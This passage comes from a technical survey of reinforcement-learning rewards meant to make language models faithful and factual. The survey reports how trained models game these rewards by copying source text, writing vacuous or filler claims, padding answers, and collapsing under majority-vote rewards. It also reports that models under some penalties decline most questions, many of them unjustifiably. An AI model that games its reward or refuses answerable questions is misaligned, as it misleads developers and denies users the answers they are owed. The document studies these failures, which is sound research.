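| None | 87.1 | 38.8% | 74 | 21.5% | 6.1% | 45.5 |
| GRPO | 98.9 | 72.8% | 14 | 18.1% | 0.0% | 27.6 |
| GRPO with KL penalty | 92.3 | 39.2% | 60 | 28.5% | 14.7% | 41.8 |
| GRPO with KL and copy penalties | 92.0 | 11.8% | 37 | 67.4% | 64.5% | 20.2 |
| DPO | 94.6 | 53.4% | 56 | 16.9% | 1.7% | 41.8 |

With GRPO alone, the reward nearly reached its maximum while the answers got much worse. They shrank from 74 words to 14, and 81% of them contained no authored sentence.

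Llama 3.1 8B learned a different shortcut under the same training. It copied very little and instead produced sentences such as "A film was made." and "A song was released." These resemble "The bridge was closed", the vacuous answer from the first section. Its reward reached 99.8 while its exact match fell to 0.5, and a developer who checked only for copying would have missed the problem.

A KL penalty with β = 0.04 kept Qwen's copying at its original level, but refusals more than doubled, and the answers became shorter and emptier. On two datasets not used in training, the two Qwen models trained this way declined to answer between 44% and 76% of the questions. Pham and colleagues argue that no other value of β would remove the shortcuts, because the best policy under a KL penalty favours a higher R at every β. A larger β shrinks both the shortcut and any real improvement.

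They then kept the KL penalty and added a penalty for copying, so that the reward became R − λc, where c is the share of copied words. For Qwen3.5-9B they set λ to 0.071, the measured difference between s_c and s_a, which should cancel the advantage of copying. Copying fell to 11.8%, but the model now declined nearly two-thirds of the questions. Its reward was still 92.0, so the checker must have counted most of these refusals as supported statements. Across all models and datasets, 47.2% of the refusals under the copy penalty were unjustified, because the passages answered the question at least in part. The untrained models refused much less often, and when they did refuse, the passages lacked the answer 85.4% of the time.

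DPO also increased copying. Pham and colleagues tried to prevent this by using only training pairs in which both answers copied about equally. The share of copied words still rose, from 38.8% to 44.9%.

GRPO makes the problem harder to correct because it assigns every sentence in an answer the same advantage, calculated for the whole answer. Pham and colleagues calculated how GRPO would treat the sentences in answers from untrained models. Among the sentences whose probability it would change, it would reinforce 72.0% of the copied ones, 58.8% of the vacuous ones and 75.5% of the grounded ones (authored, supported and not vacuous). Training therefore gives a model little information about which kind of sentence earned the reward.

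### Authored-Sentence Credit

The remedy that Pham and colleagues propose, Authored-Sentence Credit, rewards only grounded sentences and compares sentences instead of answers. For each question, training works as follows:

1. The model writes eight answers, and a program splits them into sentences.
2. The copy test gives a sentence zero credit if at least half of its words lie in copied runs.
3. The vacuity test shows the checker the sentence with the question in place of the passages. If the checker accepts it, the sentence gets zero credit.
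4. The support test shows the checker the sentence with the passages. If the checker's probability p is above 0.5, the credit is 1 − ln p / ln 0.5. Otherwise it is zero.
5. The program subtracts the average credit of all sentences in all eight answers, divides by the standard deviation, and applies the result to every token of the sentence.

The formula in the fourth step gives a credit of 0.58 for a probability of 0.75, 0.85 for 0.9, and 1 for certainty. A pass-or-fail score would give a sentence that barely passes as much credit as one the checker scores as certain.

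The invented example below has only two answers to the bridge question. The first contains a copied sentence, a vacuous one and a grounded one, and the checker accepts all three. The second contains a grounded sentence and the library sentence.

| Answer | Sentence | Advantage under GRPO | Credit | Advantage under Authored-Sentence Credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Closing date, copied from a passage | +1.00 | 0 | −0.79 |
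| 1 | "The bridge was closed." | +1.00 | 0 | −0.79 |
| 1 | 103 days, in the model's words (p = 0.9) | +1.00 | 0.85 | +1.56 |
| 2 | 103 days, in the model's words (p = 0.75) | −1.00 | 0.58 | +0.83 |
| 2 | The library sentence | −1.00 | 0 | −0.79 |

GRPO would reinforce the copied and vacuous sentences, and it would discourage a correct sentence because it is in the same answer as the sentence about the library. Authored-Sentence Credit reinforces only the two grounded sentences.

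Pham and colleagues prove that this holds in general. A sentence that fails any of the tests always gets the lowest advantage in its group, and that advantage is negative if any other sentence earns credit. This follows because a failed test gives the lowest possible credit and the fifth step never changes the order of the credits. The result applies to the checker's verdicts even when they are wrong, and it doesn't limit how many sentences the model writes.

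### Results under held-out judges

Pham and colleagues trained four models with 3 to 9 billion parameters and tested each on five datasets, three of which were not used in training. They measured the error rate of authored sentences with their main judge, Gemma-4-31B, and counted the supported ones with a smaller version of *MiniCheck*. Across the 20 combinations of model and dataset, Authored-Sentence Credit lowered the error rate by a median of 38% and increased the number of supported authored sentences per answer by a median of 46%. Both measures improved in every combination.

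The table gives averages over the five datasets for Qwen3.5-9B. The sentence-level reward scores each sentence for support but does not test for copying or vacuity. All training runs used a KL penalty.

| Training | Errors in authored sentences | Supported authored sentences per answer | Copied words | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.7% | 2.17 | 28.1% | 4.9% |
| Faithfulness reward | 3.9% | 2.03 | 27.2% | 23.3% |
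| Faithfulness reward with copy penalty | 0.9% | 1.22 | 6.2% | 79.7% |
| Sentence-level reward | 3.1% | 2.16 | 30.9% | 11.8% |
| Authored-Sentence Credit | 2.9% | 3.04 | 22.2% | 0.2% |

The error rate alone doesn't distinguish the methods well. The other three lowered it by 31% to 36% at the median, and Qwen3.5-9B had its lowest error rate with the copy penalty because it refused most questions. Authored-Sentence Credit differs in that the model also wrote more supported sentences. Whether it has the lowest error rate depends on which other methods are excluded. Pham and colleagues exclude a method on a dataset if copying, vacuous sentences or refusals rise more than 3 percentage points above the untrained model, or if answers become more than 15% shorter. Under this rule, Authored-Sentence Credit has the lowest error rate in 18 of the 20 combinations. With a margin of 10 points instead of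 3, that falls to 8.

When trained without the copy test, Qwen3.5-9B copied 33.3% of its words, more than before training. Training without the vacuity test raised its error rate on ExpertQA, a dataset not used in training, from 3.7% to 7.5%. When the advantage was calculated for whole answers, the model wrote slightly more supported sentences, but its error rate rose on four of the five datasets.

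The small *MiniCheck* model is not fully independent because the reward came from a larger checker in the same family. But Gemma, which comes from a different family, also found more supported authored sentences in every combination. Two human annotators checked one sentence from each model for each of 250 questions, without knowing which model wrote it. They found 33.2% of Llama 3.1 8B's sentences unsupported before training and 24.8% after. This is a relative drop of about 25%, compared with the 38% implied by Gemma's error rates for the same model and dataset. The two measurements sample sentences differently, so they needn't agree exactly, but the human result suggests a smaller benefit.

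Whole answers improved less clearly than single sentences. Two language models compared whole answers and rated the trained and untrained models about equal. The human annotators compared 75 pairs and preferred the trained model in 22, the untrained one in 12 and neither in 41.

The method rewards writing but never refusal, so the trained models often answer when they should decline. In 181 cases where the untrained model rightly refused and the trained one answered, Gemma usually rated the refusal higher, and the trained model's win rate was 32.3%, counting ties as half a win. Adding a reward for justified refusals, like the one Sim and colleagues used, might fix this, but Pham and colleagues leave that for future work.

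A model could also evade the copy test by changing a few words, because the test detects only matching strings. Pham and colleagues found no sign of this. Close paraphrases became less common in 17 of the 20 combinations, and fewer authored sentences fell just below the copying threshold than before training. A longer run or a larger model might still learn to do this. The researchers trained each competing method only once per model, and Authored-Sentence Credit only once on each of the two Llama models. All these results come from one October 2026 preprint, so other researchers have had little time to try to reproduce them.

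### What string matching and citation look-ups leave unchecked

Some rewards are based on a narrower question that a simple program can answer, such as whether a phrase occurs in the source or whether a cited paper exists, so they don't rely on a fallible checker.

*EAGER* (Adjali, Liang and colleagues, 2026) uses string matching to train a model that extracts events from text. Given "The city closed the bridge on 3 March", the model should extract the word that signals the event ("closed") and its details (the bridge and the date). Copying phrases from the source can't be a shortcut because it is the task. One of the six rewards is for extracting only phrases that appear word for word in the source, which makes invented phrases easy to catch.

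Adding this reward to one for accuracy and valid format raised the average F1 over seven datasets from 27.4 to 28.7, and the model invented fewer phrases. But it missed 2,422 more event details, the largest increase from any of the added rewards, probably because leaving out a doubtful phrase can't lower the share of phrases that match. The reward also doesn't check whether the model gave a phrase the right role. If the model lists 14 June as the date when the bridge closed, the phrase passes because it occurs in the passages, even if the bridge closed on another day.

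String matching can also be too strict. Sim and colleagues applied their reward to models already trained on GPT-4's answers, and the models got worse at questions with short, list-style answers. They suggest that the models became cautious and gave only one or two answers when the documents contained more. They also note that exact matching can reject a correct answer over a small difference in wording or punctuation.

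Goyal's *Reducing Citation Hallucinations in Large Language Models*, a student project at Stanford University, rewards citations that exist. The model, Llama 3.1 8B, gets no documents and has to cite medical papers from memory. A program looks up every reference in two scholarly indexes, and the reward is

R = (real references − 2 × fabricated references) / (all references),

minus up to 0.1 for sentences without a citation. An answer with no references gets −1. On 40 test questions, with four answers to each, the share of fabricated references fell from 85.5% to 76.7%. The number of real ones rose from 168 to 287, but more than three-quarters were still fabricated. The project used one test set and one random seed, and performance declined slightly when training continued.

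This program rejects made-up papers even when they have a convincing title and a famous author, and it accepted no fabricated references in a test on 47 references. But a model can still game the reward by citing nothing. Goyal gave answers without references a score of −1 to prevent this, yet a model still scores better that way unless more than a third of its references are real. The trained model's average reward was −1.31, so it would have scored higher by citing nothing, but it continued to give between seven and eight references per answer. It wrote only four answers per question during training, so it may rarely have produced one without references for GRPO to reinforce.

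Goyal also found that the reward does not measure relevance. On one specialised question, the trained model shifted toward citing famous papers on other subjects, which receive full reward because they exist. A real paper on the right subject may also fail to support the sentence that cites it. To detect that, a developer would need the paper's text and a checker to read it, and the policy could then exploit the checker's errors.

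## Experiments with factuality rewards for open questions, and an independent reproduction

The rewards in the previous section compare an answer with documents supplied with the question, but many questions have no such documents. If a user asks for a biography of a garden designer, the model has to answer from memory, and a reward can only compare the answer with evidence that a search finds afterwards. Such a reward measures factuality rather than faithfulness, so a true statement earns credit regardless of its source.

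### Scoring an answer claim by claim

A long answer usually mixes true and false statements. The standard way to score one has three steps:

1. A language model extracts the separate claims from the answer.
2. A program searches the web or Wikipedia for evidence on each claim.
3. A language model judges whether the evidence supports the claim.

If the answer contains T claims and the judge accepts S of them, the precision is P = S / T. An answer can reach full precision with a single safe claim, so many evaluations add recall at K, which compares S with the number of true claims that a full answer should contain:

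R_K = min(1, S / K).

F1@K is the F1 score of P and R_K. The invented answers below show its effect for K = 20.

| Answer | Claims | Supported | Precision | Recall at 20 | F1@20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One safe sentence | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Short | 10 | 8 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.53 |
| Long | 40 | 20 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.67 |

F1@20 ranks the long answer highest even though half of its claims lack support. The value of K is also only a convention, and evaluators often set it to the median number of claims in the answers of the models they are comparing, so adding a model can change every model's score.

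*Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, 2026) compares three common versions of this procedure. FActScore (2023) splits biographies into atomic facts, each containing one piece of information, but its extraction method doesn't suit other subjects. SAFE (2024) covers other subjects, rewrites claims to replace vague references such as "he", and drops claims that are irrelevant to the question. VeriScore (2024) extracts only claims that evidence could settle, and reads the neighbouring sentences during extraction so that the claims don't need rewriting. Its developers argued that SAFE's relevance check also removed many verifiable claims. VeriScore gives full credit to true claims even if they are irrelevant to the question.

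### A reward with three terms

Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, a paper that first appeared in August 2025, turned VeriScore into a reward for reinforcement learning. The original program took about two minutes per answer, which is too slow for training, and they reduced this to under five seconds by running its steps in parallel. A malformed answer gets −1. Any other answer gets

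R = S / (1 + T) + λ log(1 + S) + μW,

where W is 1 if a language model prefers the answer to one by the untrained model, and 0 otherwise. Each term has its own purpose:

- The precision term, S / (1 + T), discourages false claims. The added 1 avoids a division by zero when an answer contains no claims.
- The detail term, λ log(1 + S), is there to stop the model from raising its precision by writing less.
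- The relevance term, μW, is there to stop it from padding the answer with true statements about other things. In an early run, the model was asked who Leon Wildes is. It answered that he is an immigration attorney, then listed a large number of correct facts about immigration law.

The precision term already favours longer answers slightly. An answer with 9 of 10 claims supported gets 9/11, or 0.82, while one with 90 of 100 gets 90/101, or 0.89. The longer answer would still score higher with only 83 supported claims. S / (1 + T) equals P × T / (1 + T), and the factor T / (1 + T) is already 0.97 at 30 claims, so this effect fades as answers grow.

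Padding with easy claims raises the reward much more. Suppose a biography has 28 claims, 12 of them supported, giving a precision term of 12/29, or 0.41. Adding ten true statements about immigration law raises this to 22/39, or 0.56. Plain precision would rise by about as much. The gain of 0.15 is greater than the 0.1 that the relevance term can contribute when μ = 0.1, the value Chen and colleagues used, so padding raises the reward even if it makes the answer lose the comparison.

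Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was trained first on 3,000 examples of reasoning followed by a precise answer, and then with a version of GRPO on about 4,000 questions. The table gives averages over six benchmarks. The win rate is the share of comparisons in which GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answer to the original model's.

| Reward terms | λ | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate |
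|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | – | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Precision | 0 | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail | 0.01 | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance | 0 | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three | 0.01 | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| All three | 0.1 | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

The main published model was trained on precision and relevance, without the detail term. Its precision is 23.1 points above the untrained model's, and it makes 23% more supported claims. The detail term was unnecessary, because the model trained on precision alone also made more supported claims than it did before training. Its answers were padded rather than too short, and adding the detail term made the padding worse. Training on precision and detail together gave the highest precision in the table and one of the highest counts of supported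 claims, so a developer who looked only at VeriScore would have chosen that model. However, GPT-4o preferred the untrained model's answers to that model's in nearly two-thirds of comparisons.

DPO on pairs of answers with different precision reached 67.8% precision, nearly the same as the main model, but a win rate of only 37.8%. Chen and colleagues had matched the two answers in each pair for length, so this loss of quality isn't simply due to training on pairs in which the shorter answer won.

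Training and evaluation used different models to extract and judge claims, but both followed the VeriScore procedure, so an irrelevant true claim counts in both. The win rate is the only safeguard against padding, and it also comes from a language model. Chen and colleagues did not have people check the answers, citing cost.

### Payoffs that favour refusal

KnowRL (Ren et al., 2026) trains models on short questions with known answers. The reward is 2 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 1 for declining to answer. By the abstention formula from the theory section, with a = 2, b = 1 and c = 1, answering has a higher expected reward than declining only if the model's chance of being right is above two-thirds. A separate term gives wrong answers some credit for true statements in the reasoning, which lowers the threshold somewhat.

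Small models know the answers to few difficult factual questions, so under these payoffs they should refuse nearly all of them. Amatya and colleagues trained KnowRL several times, and whether the model learned to do this depended on the training setup. The table gives the refusal rate (%) in each fifth of three runs.

| Run | First | Second | Third | Fourth | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As the paper describes | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
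| Without the initial supervised training | 7.2 | 14.2 | 33.7 | 93.1 | 96.8 |
| With the learning rate in the released code | 0.9 | 15.7 | 85.2 | 99.2 | 98.4 |

All three runs used the same rewards for answering and refusing. The initial supervised training made refusals rare, and GRPO can't reinforce a response that the model hardly ever gives. A learning rate ten times higher was enough to overcome this. The stable run ended with an average reward of about −0.64, although refusing everything would have scored far higher. Training hadn't reached that bad optimum, so the same rewards would still be risky in a longer run.

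The released KnowRL model does refuse difficult questions most of the time. On 500 questions from SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, its refusals rose from 10.2% to 93.0%, and its correct answers dropped from nine to two. Its reported accuracy still rose, from 2.0% (9 of 449 attempts) to 5.7% (2 of 35), because the measure excludes refusals. Two correct answers are too few to tell whether the model got better at choosing which questions to attempt.

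### Five methods on one model

KnowRL was one of five methods that Amatya and colleagues reproduced in October 2026. The other four were:

- FLAME (Lin and colleagues, 2024), which fine-tunes a model on its own answers to factual questions, then applies DPO to pairs of answers ranked by precision.
- FactAlign (Huang and Chen, 2024), which labels whole answers and single sentences as desirable or undesirable. An answer is desirable if its F1@100 is above the model's own average.
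- FactGRPO, their name for the method of Chen and colleagues.
- FAITH (Dong and colleagues, 2026), which samples several answers to estimate whether the model knows something, writes this estimate into the prompt, and trains with PPO.

The independent reproduction first repeated each method in its original set-up, and none reproduced in full. FLAME improved the accuracy of biographies by 2.6 points over ordinary training, compared with a published gain of 5.6. But its answers won only 37.7% of comparisons with the ordinary model's, so the claim that it improves factuality without making answers less helpful did not hold. FactAlign's released model scored 2.7 points higher on F1@100 than the model it was trained from, but a retrained version scored 2.6 points lower, probably because some of the original training data was missing. FAITH raised precision by 0.33 points instead of 1.20, and the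 trained model almost never refused a question, although FAITH is partly meant to make models refuse questions they can't answer.

The five papers used different models, questions and metrics, so to compare the methods fairly, Amatya and colleagues then trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with each one and gave the resulting models the same tests. The long-form tests were biographies and Alpaca-Fact, a set of factual requests like those users make. All figures in the table are percentages except the number of claims, and an asterisk marks a significant difference from the untrained model.

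| Method | Claims per biography | Precision, biographies | After removing irrelevant claims | F1@20 after removing them | Precision, Alpaca-Fact | After removing irrelevant claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 27.6 | 35.1 | 28.3 | 32.5 | 61.8 | 49.1 |
| FLAME | 23.5 | 33.8 | 29.4 | 32.4 | 62.1 | 50.0 |
| FactAlign | 27.1 | 34.3 | 28.4 | 32.6 | 59.8 | 48.4 |
| KnowRL | 29.8 | 28.1* | 23.7* | 29.1* | 58.2 | 47.1 |
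| FactGRPO | 25.4 | 34.2 | 30.1 | 34.2* | 62.4 | 47.1 |
| FAITH | 0.6 | 37.4 | 37.2* | 3.6* | 10.1* | 9.7* |

No method was significantly better than the untrained model overall, and only two long-form results were significantly better. One is FAITH's precision on biographies without irrelevant claims, which is an artefact. FAITH's supervised training uses short reference answers, so its typical "biography" was three words long, and its outputs contained 0.4 supported claims on average. The other is FactGRPO's F1@20 on biographies, which was 1.7 points above the untrained model's. The gain is not significant for F1@23.

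The short-form tests were 1,000 SimpleQA questions and all 817 questions in TruthfulQA, which covers common misconceptions.

| Method | SimpleQA right | SimpleQA wrong | SimpleQA declined | TruthfulQA right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 3.4% | 15.4% | 81.2% | 41.6% |
| FLAME | 3.2% | 11.7% | 85.1% | 42.4% |
| FactAlign | 3.2% | 15.5% | 81.3% | 43.5% |
| KnowRL | 3.2% | 14.6% | 82.2% | 40.3% |
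| FactGRPO | 5.2% | 53.4% | 41.4% | 23.1% |
| FAITH | 4.9% | 95.1% | 0.0% | 17.0% |

FactGRPO and FAITH would rank first on a SimpleQA leaderboard that counts only correct answers, but they also give by far the most wrong answers. Reinforcement learning did not cause this, because each model already gave almost the same answers after supervised training alone. For all the methods with a separate supervised stage, the later stage changed accuracy on the short questions by at most 0.7 points, and precision and F1@K on the long ones by less than three points.

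### True claims that don't answer the question

When asked for a biography of the garden designer Diego Suarez, one FactGRPO model wrote that it had no information about him and then explained what garden designers do. Its factuality score was 0.93. Amatya and colleagues call such true but irrelevant statements filler claims. They occur in 36% of FactGRPO's biographies, and the FactGRPO reward increases with the number of filler claims.

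Removing irrelevant claims lowers precision by 4 to 7 points on biographies and by 11 to 15 on Alpaca-Fact for every model that writes long answers. These drops are probably too large, because the filter also removes many relevant claims. Two of the researchers checked a sample of claims, and where they reached the same verdict on a claim labeled "irrelevant", they agreed with the label only 55% of the time.

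Amatya and colleagues treat the filler as a case of reward hacking. Filler does earn reward, but their figures don't show that training on this reward produced more of it. At 36%, FactGRPO's share of filler is the lowest among the methods that write long biographies, and the highest is 46%. Removing irrelevant claims also lowered the untrained model's score on biographies by 6.8 points, compared with 4.1 for FactGRPO. On Alpaca-Fact, FactGRPO lost more, 15.3 points compared with 12.7 for the untrained model. Chen and colleagues provide better evidence that models learn to pad. When they rewarded precision and detail without relevance, their win rates fell to 36.9%.

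For some methods, training hardly raised the reward. Amatya and colleagues scored every model's answers with every method's reward. FLAME's reward was slightly lower for the FLAME-trained model's answers than for the untrained model's, and KnowRL's reward was almost the same for the KnowRL-trained model's answers as for the untrained model's. These two models failed to learn from their rewards, which is a different problem from exploiting them.

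### What the reproduction leaves open

The main limitation is that Amatya and colleagues trained FactGRPO for only 400 steps, whereas the original run had about 3,700. They also adjusted a small set of added weights instead of the whole model. The average reward rose from 0.70 to 0.72. In FactGRPO's original set-up, precision on biographies rose by 1.1 points, compared with the published 21.2. Before measuring it, the researchers had predicted a gain far below the published one. Because the reward barely rose, the result doesn't show what a higher reward would do. It is equally consistent with full-length training producing the published gains or much smaller ones.

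The other comparisons have similar but smaller limits. Amatya and colleagues trained each method once, on one 8-billion-parameter model, with smaller budgets than the original papers used. For the common test, FLAME was trained partly on answers from an older 70-billion-parameter model, although the method calls for a model's own answers.

Their measurements are also uncertain, as they point out themselves:

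- Claims: VeriScore extracted the same list of claims twice for fewer than half of the answers.
- K: the untrained model's F1@K on biographies falls from 0.44 to 0.33 when K rises from 5 to 29.
- Evidence: checking claims against the subject's Wikipedia article instead of the web lowers precision by about 20 points. FactGRPO then has significantly higher precision than the untrained model.
- Judge: a different language model changed up to a third of the grades on TruthfulQA, though FactGRPO and FAITH still did much worse than the others.

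Two researchers labelled a sample of 300 claims. Where they agreed, 97% of VeriScore's acceptances were correct, but only 65% of its rejections were. A reward based on VeriScore would therefore often penalize claims that the evidence supports.

*Only Say What You Know* (Luo, Peng and colleagues, 2026) also tests the three-term reward, as a baseline for its own method. VeriScore's F1, averaged over five benchmarks, rose from 61.5 to 68.0 for Llama-3.1-8B and from 67.5 to 69.2 for Qwen3-14B, but fell by about half a point for Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B. Researchers have little reason to overstate a baseline's results, so the gain for Llama is good evidence that the reward can raise this score in a longer run. The Qwen results suggest that it doesn't do so for every model.

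### A confidence for every claim

Two methods from 2026 teach models to estimate how reliable each part of an answer is and to leave out the doubtful parts. A model that refuses whenever it is unsure also leaves out the parts it could answer correctly.

Liu and Wang (2026), in *Think Through Uncertainty*, train a model to reason about a question and then list its claims, each with a confidence between 0 and 1. A program can drop the claims below a chosen confidence before the model writes the final answer. After teaching the format, and using reinforcement learning to keep the claims relevant and checkable, training has two more stages:

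1. Calibration: another model corrects the confidences in a list of claims, using VeriScore's verdicts, and leaves the claims unchanged. DPO then trains the model to prefer the corrected list.
2. Factuality: GRPO rewards correct claims. This reward applies only to the words of the claims, so it can't directly change the confidences.

In the factuality stage, a correct claim adds 0.4 to the reward and an incorrect one subtracts 0.6. By the same abstention formula, including a claim raises the expected reward only if its chance of being correct is above 0.6. Correct but irrelevant claims would also add 0.4 each, so the method relies on a separate check that gives the whole answer a reward of −1 if a language model judges its claims not relevant enough.

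Liu and Wang also tried rewarding correctness and calibration together, scoring confidence highest when it matched the verdict. About 95% of the confidence values rose above 0.9, although roughly one claim in six was wrong. As the model improved, most claims were correct, so high confidence was nearly always rewarded. GRPO also compares whole answers containing different claims, and the differences in correctness obscured those in calibration. The DPO pairs avoid this because both lists in a pair contain the same claims.

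With separate stages, the AUC on FactBench, a set of difficult factual prompts, reached 0.667, while the joint reward reached at most 0.621. This is still a weak signal, because an incorrect claim outranks a correct one about a third of the time. On biographies, the trained model's AUC was 0.676, slightly below the 0.691 that Liu and Wang obtained from the untrained model's word probabilities.

Liu and Wang report a precision of 65.9% on biographies, compared with 47.1% for Chen and colleagues, but these figures don't establish that the newer method is better. Liu and Wang copied the 47.1% from the earlier paper, which measured precision differently. Their method supplies its own list of claims, so it skips VeriScore's extraction step. For the untrained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, they report 45.7%, whereas Chen and colleagues report 25.9% and Amatya and colleagues report 35.1%. The gain over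 the untrained model is 20.2 points in Liu and Wang's paper and 21.2 points in Chen and colleagues'.

Luo and colleagues apply the same idea to the reasoning that comes before an answer. VeriScore checks each step of the model's reasoning, and a program marks the step as reliable if enough of its claims have support. GPT-5 then rewrites the original answer to keep only what the reliable steps support. The model learns from these examples to mark its own steps and write its answer accordingly, without searching.

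| Model | Start | Three-term reward | Marked reasoning steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 60.6 | 59.9 | 63.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 65.6 | 65.2 | 69.1 |
| Qwen3-14B | 67.5 | 69.2 | 73.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 61.5 | 68.0 | 71.8 |

The scores are again VeriScore's F1. A method that trains models to abstain scored far lower, at 24.2 for Llama-3.1-8B, because a refusal contains no supported claims. Part of the improvement comes from the rewritten answers alone. Without the reliability marks, Qwen3-14B averaged 69.7 and Llama-3.1-8B 67.8, so the marks added three to four points. The models do use the marks, since their answers grew longer when Luo and colleagues changed unreliable marks to reliable ones and shorter when they did the opposite.

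The improvement came with shorter final answers, by 56% to 63% for the Qwen models. F1 partly accounts for missing detail, but a user who wants a full answer may still prefer the longer version. VeriScore supplied both the training labels and the final scores, and GPT-5 both rewrote the training answers and acted as judge in the evaluation. Human evaluation would therefore be more informative than another benchmark.

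### A critic that picks the claims to check

Checking every claim in every answer is expensive. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RLAC*, check only a few claims per answer and train a second model, the critic, to choose them. For biographies, each round works as follows:

1. The generator writes ten biographies of a person.
2. The critic reads each one and names four facts that are likely to be wrong.
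3. FActScore checks those facts against Wikipedia.
4. If a fact is wrong, the critic earns 1 and the generator 0. If it is right, the generator earns 1 and the critic 0.
5. DPO updates both models.

If 3 of an answer's 27 facts are wrong, four facts picked at random include at least one wrong fact only 39% of the time. A perfect critic would always name one, so it would pass an answer only if every fact in it were correct.

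The table gives results for Qwen3-8B, which had to write eight sentences per biography. For comparison, Wu and colleagues trained the same model with FactTune-FS, a method that checks every fact.

| Method | Correct facts | Incorrect facts | FActScore | Checks during training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 22.5 | 12.0 | 0.653 | – |
| Every fact checked | 25.1 | 3.8 | 0.867 | 438,949 |
| Trained critic | 24.3 | 3.0 | 0.889 | 76,800 |

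The critic's choices gave slightly higher precision with fewer than a fifth of the checks. The precision difference is small for a test on 50 biographies, so the reduction in checks is the more convincing result.

The critic has to keep learning. Wu and colleagues compared a trained critic with a fixed one, using a smaller generator, Qwen3-4B. FActScore was similar with both, 0.825 with the fixed critic and 0.817 with the trained one. But with the fixed critic, the generator wrote only 17.8 correct facts per biography, fewer than before training, compared with 21.6 with the trained critic. The generator had adapted to the fixed critic, and about 81% of the facts that critic flagged were correct, compared with about 60% for the trained critic. In a similar experiment on programming, the share of test cases that exposed a real error fell from 42.3% to 33.9% for the fixed critic but stayed above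 39% for the trained one.

Training also depends on the accuracy of the final check. When random verdicts replaced FActScore's, the model's score fell slightly during training, from 0.619 to 0.607.

This reward has the opposite bias to S / (1 + T). Each extra claim gives the critic another target and can't raise the reward by itself, so a model gains nothing from padding and can benefit from leaving out doubtful facts. The fixed number of sentences limits how much it can leave out. An irrelevant sentence about garden designers in general would still pass, because the critic only checks for false claims. FActScore both checked the facts in training and measured the results, so a held-out judge would be needed to find out how much of the improvement depends on FActScore's errors.

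## Experiments in which the model's own votes, confidence or verdicts are the reward

The rewards in the previous two sections depend on evidence from outside the model, such as supplied passages, web searches or reference answers. Collecting that evidence is expensive, and for some questions nobody has it. An intrinsic reward is computed from the model's own votes, confidence or verdicts, so it needs no outside evidence. But an answer that earns this reward is a self-validating claim, and training makes the model more likely to repeat it.

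### How a program computes the rewards

The best-known method is test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL), which Zuo and colleagues introduced in 2025. It uses the majority reward from the theory section. The model writes a group of answers to each question (8 to 64 in most of the experiments below), and GRPO reinforces those that match the most common answer. The method is called "test-time" because it trains the model on the test questions, without the correct answers. Many later experiments use the same reward on a separate training set.

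Other intrinsic rewards are based on the model's confidence or on a verdict it is asked to give. He et al. collect the first five formulas in the table, and *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (Rentschler and Roberts, 2026) uses the last.

| Reward | Formula for an answer of n tokens |
|---|---|
| Majority vote | 1 if the final answer is the most common in its group, otherwise 0 |
| Self-certainty | average of KL(U ‖ π_t) over the n tokens |
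| Token-level entropy | −1 × average of H(π_t) over the n tokens |
| Trajectory-level entropy | average of log p_t over the n tokens |
| Probability | p_1 × p_2 × … × p_n |
| Own verdict | log of the model's probability of replying "Yes" to "Is the answer correct?" |

Here π_t is the model's probability distribution over tokens at position t, and p_t is the probability it assigned to the token it generated. U is the uniform distribution. H is entropy, which is zero when one token has all the probability and highest when all tokens are equally likely.

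### One question with a wrong majority

The invented example below uses the bridge question from the theory section, but with ordinary training instead of ideal updates. It shows groups of eight answers at four points in training.

| Point in training | 104 (wrong) | 103 (right) | Other | Advantage of 104 | Advantage of the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 4 | 3 | 1 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| Early | 5 | 2 | 1 | +0.77 | −1.29 |
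| Later | 7 | 1 | 0 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| End | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |

Rewarding the correct answer, 103, would have given it an advantage of +1.29 at the start. Under majority voting its advantage is negative, and GRPO discourages each remaining copy more strongly as the answer becomes rarer. Once all the answers in the group are the same, the question no longer affects the update.

He et al. trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a small model without instruction tuning, on 25 mathematics problems one at a time, with trajectory-level entropy as the reward. On 22 problems, the model became more certain of the answer it had preferred at the start, whether right or wrong. On two, its preferred answer changed from wrong to right, and on one, from right to wrong. On the two that improved, the highest-reward sample was usually correct even while the model's preferred answer was still wrong.

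### Early gains and later collapse

Majority voting seems to work well at first when the set of questions is large. An experiment by He and colleagues trained the same model twice on about 17,000 mathematics problems, once with rewards for matching the majority vote and once with rewards for matching the correct answer. On three sets of competition problems, the vote-trained model initially did at least as well as the other. Then it collapsed, meaning that its measured reward kept rising while its true accuracy fell.

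To test whether poor settings alone caused this, He and colleagues varied the sampling temperature, batch size, KL penalty and number of answers per question for five intrinsic rewards. Nearly every setting eventually led to a decline. Combining the most stable settings delayed collapse until about 1,000 steps, or roughly four passes through the data. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) cites an earlier paper, *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (Shafayat and colleagues, 2025), as evidence that voting can recover most of the gain from correct answers but can also collapse.

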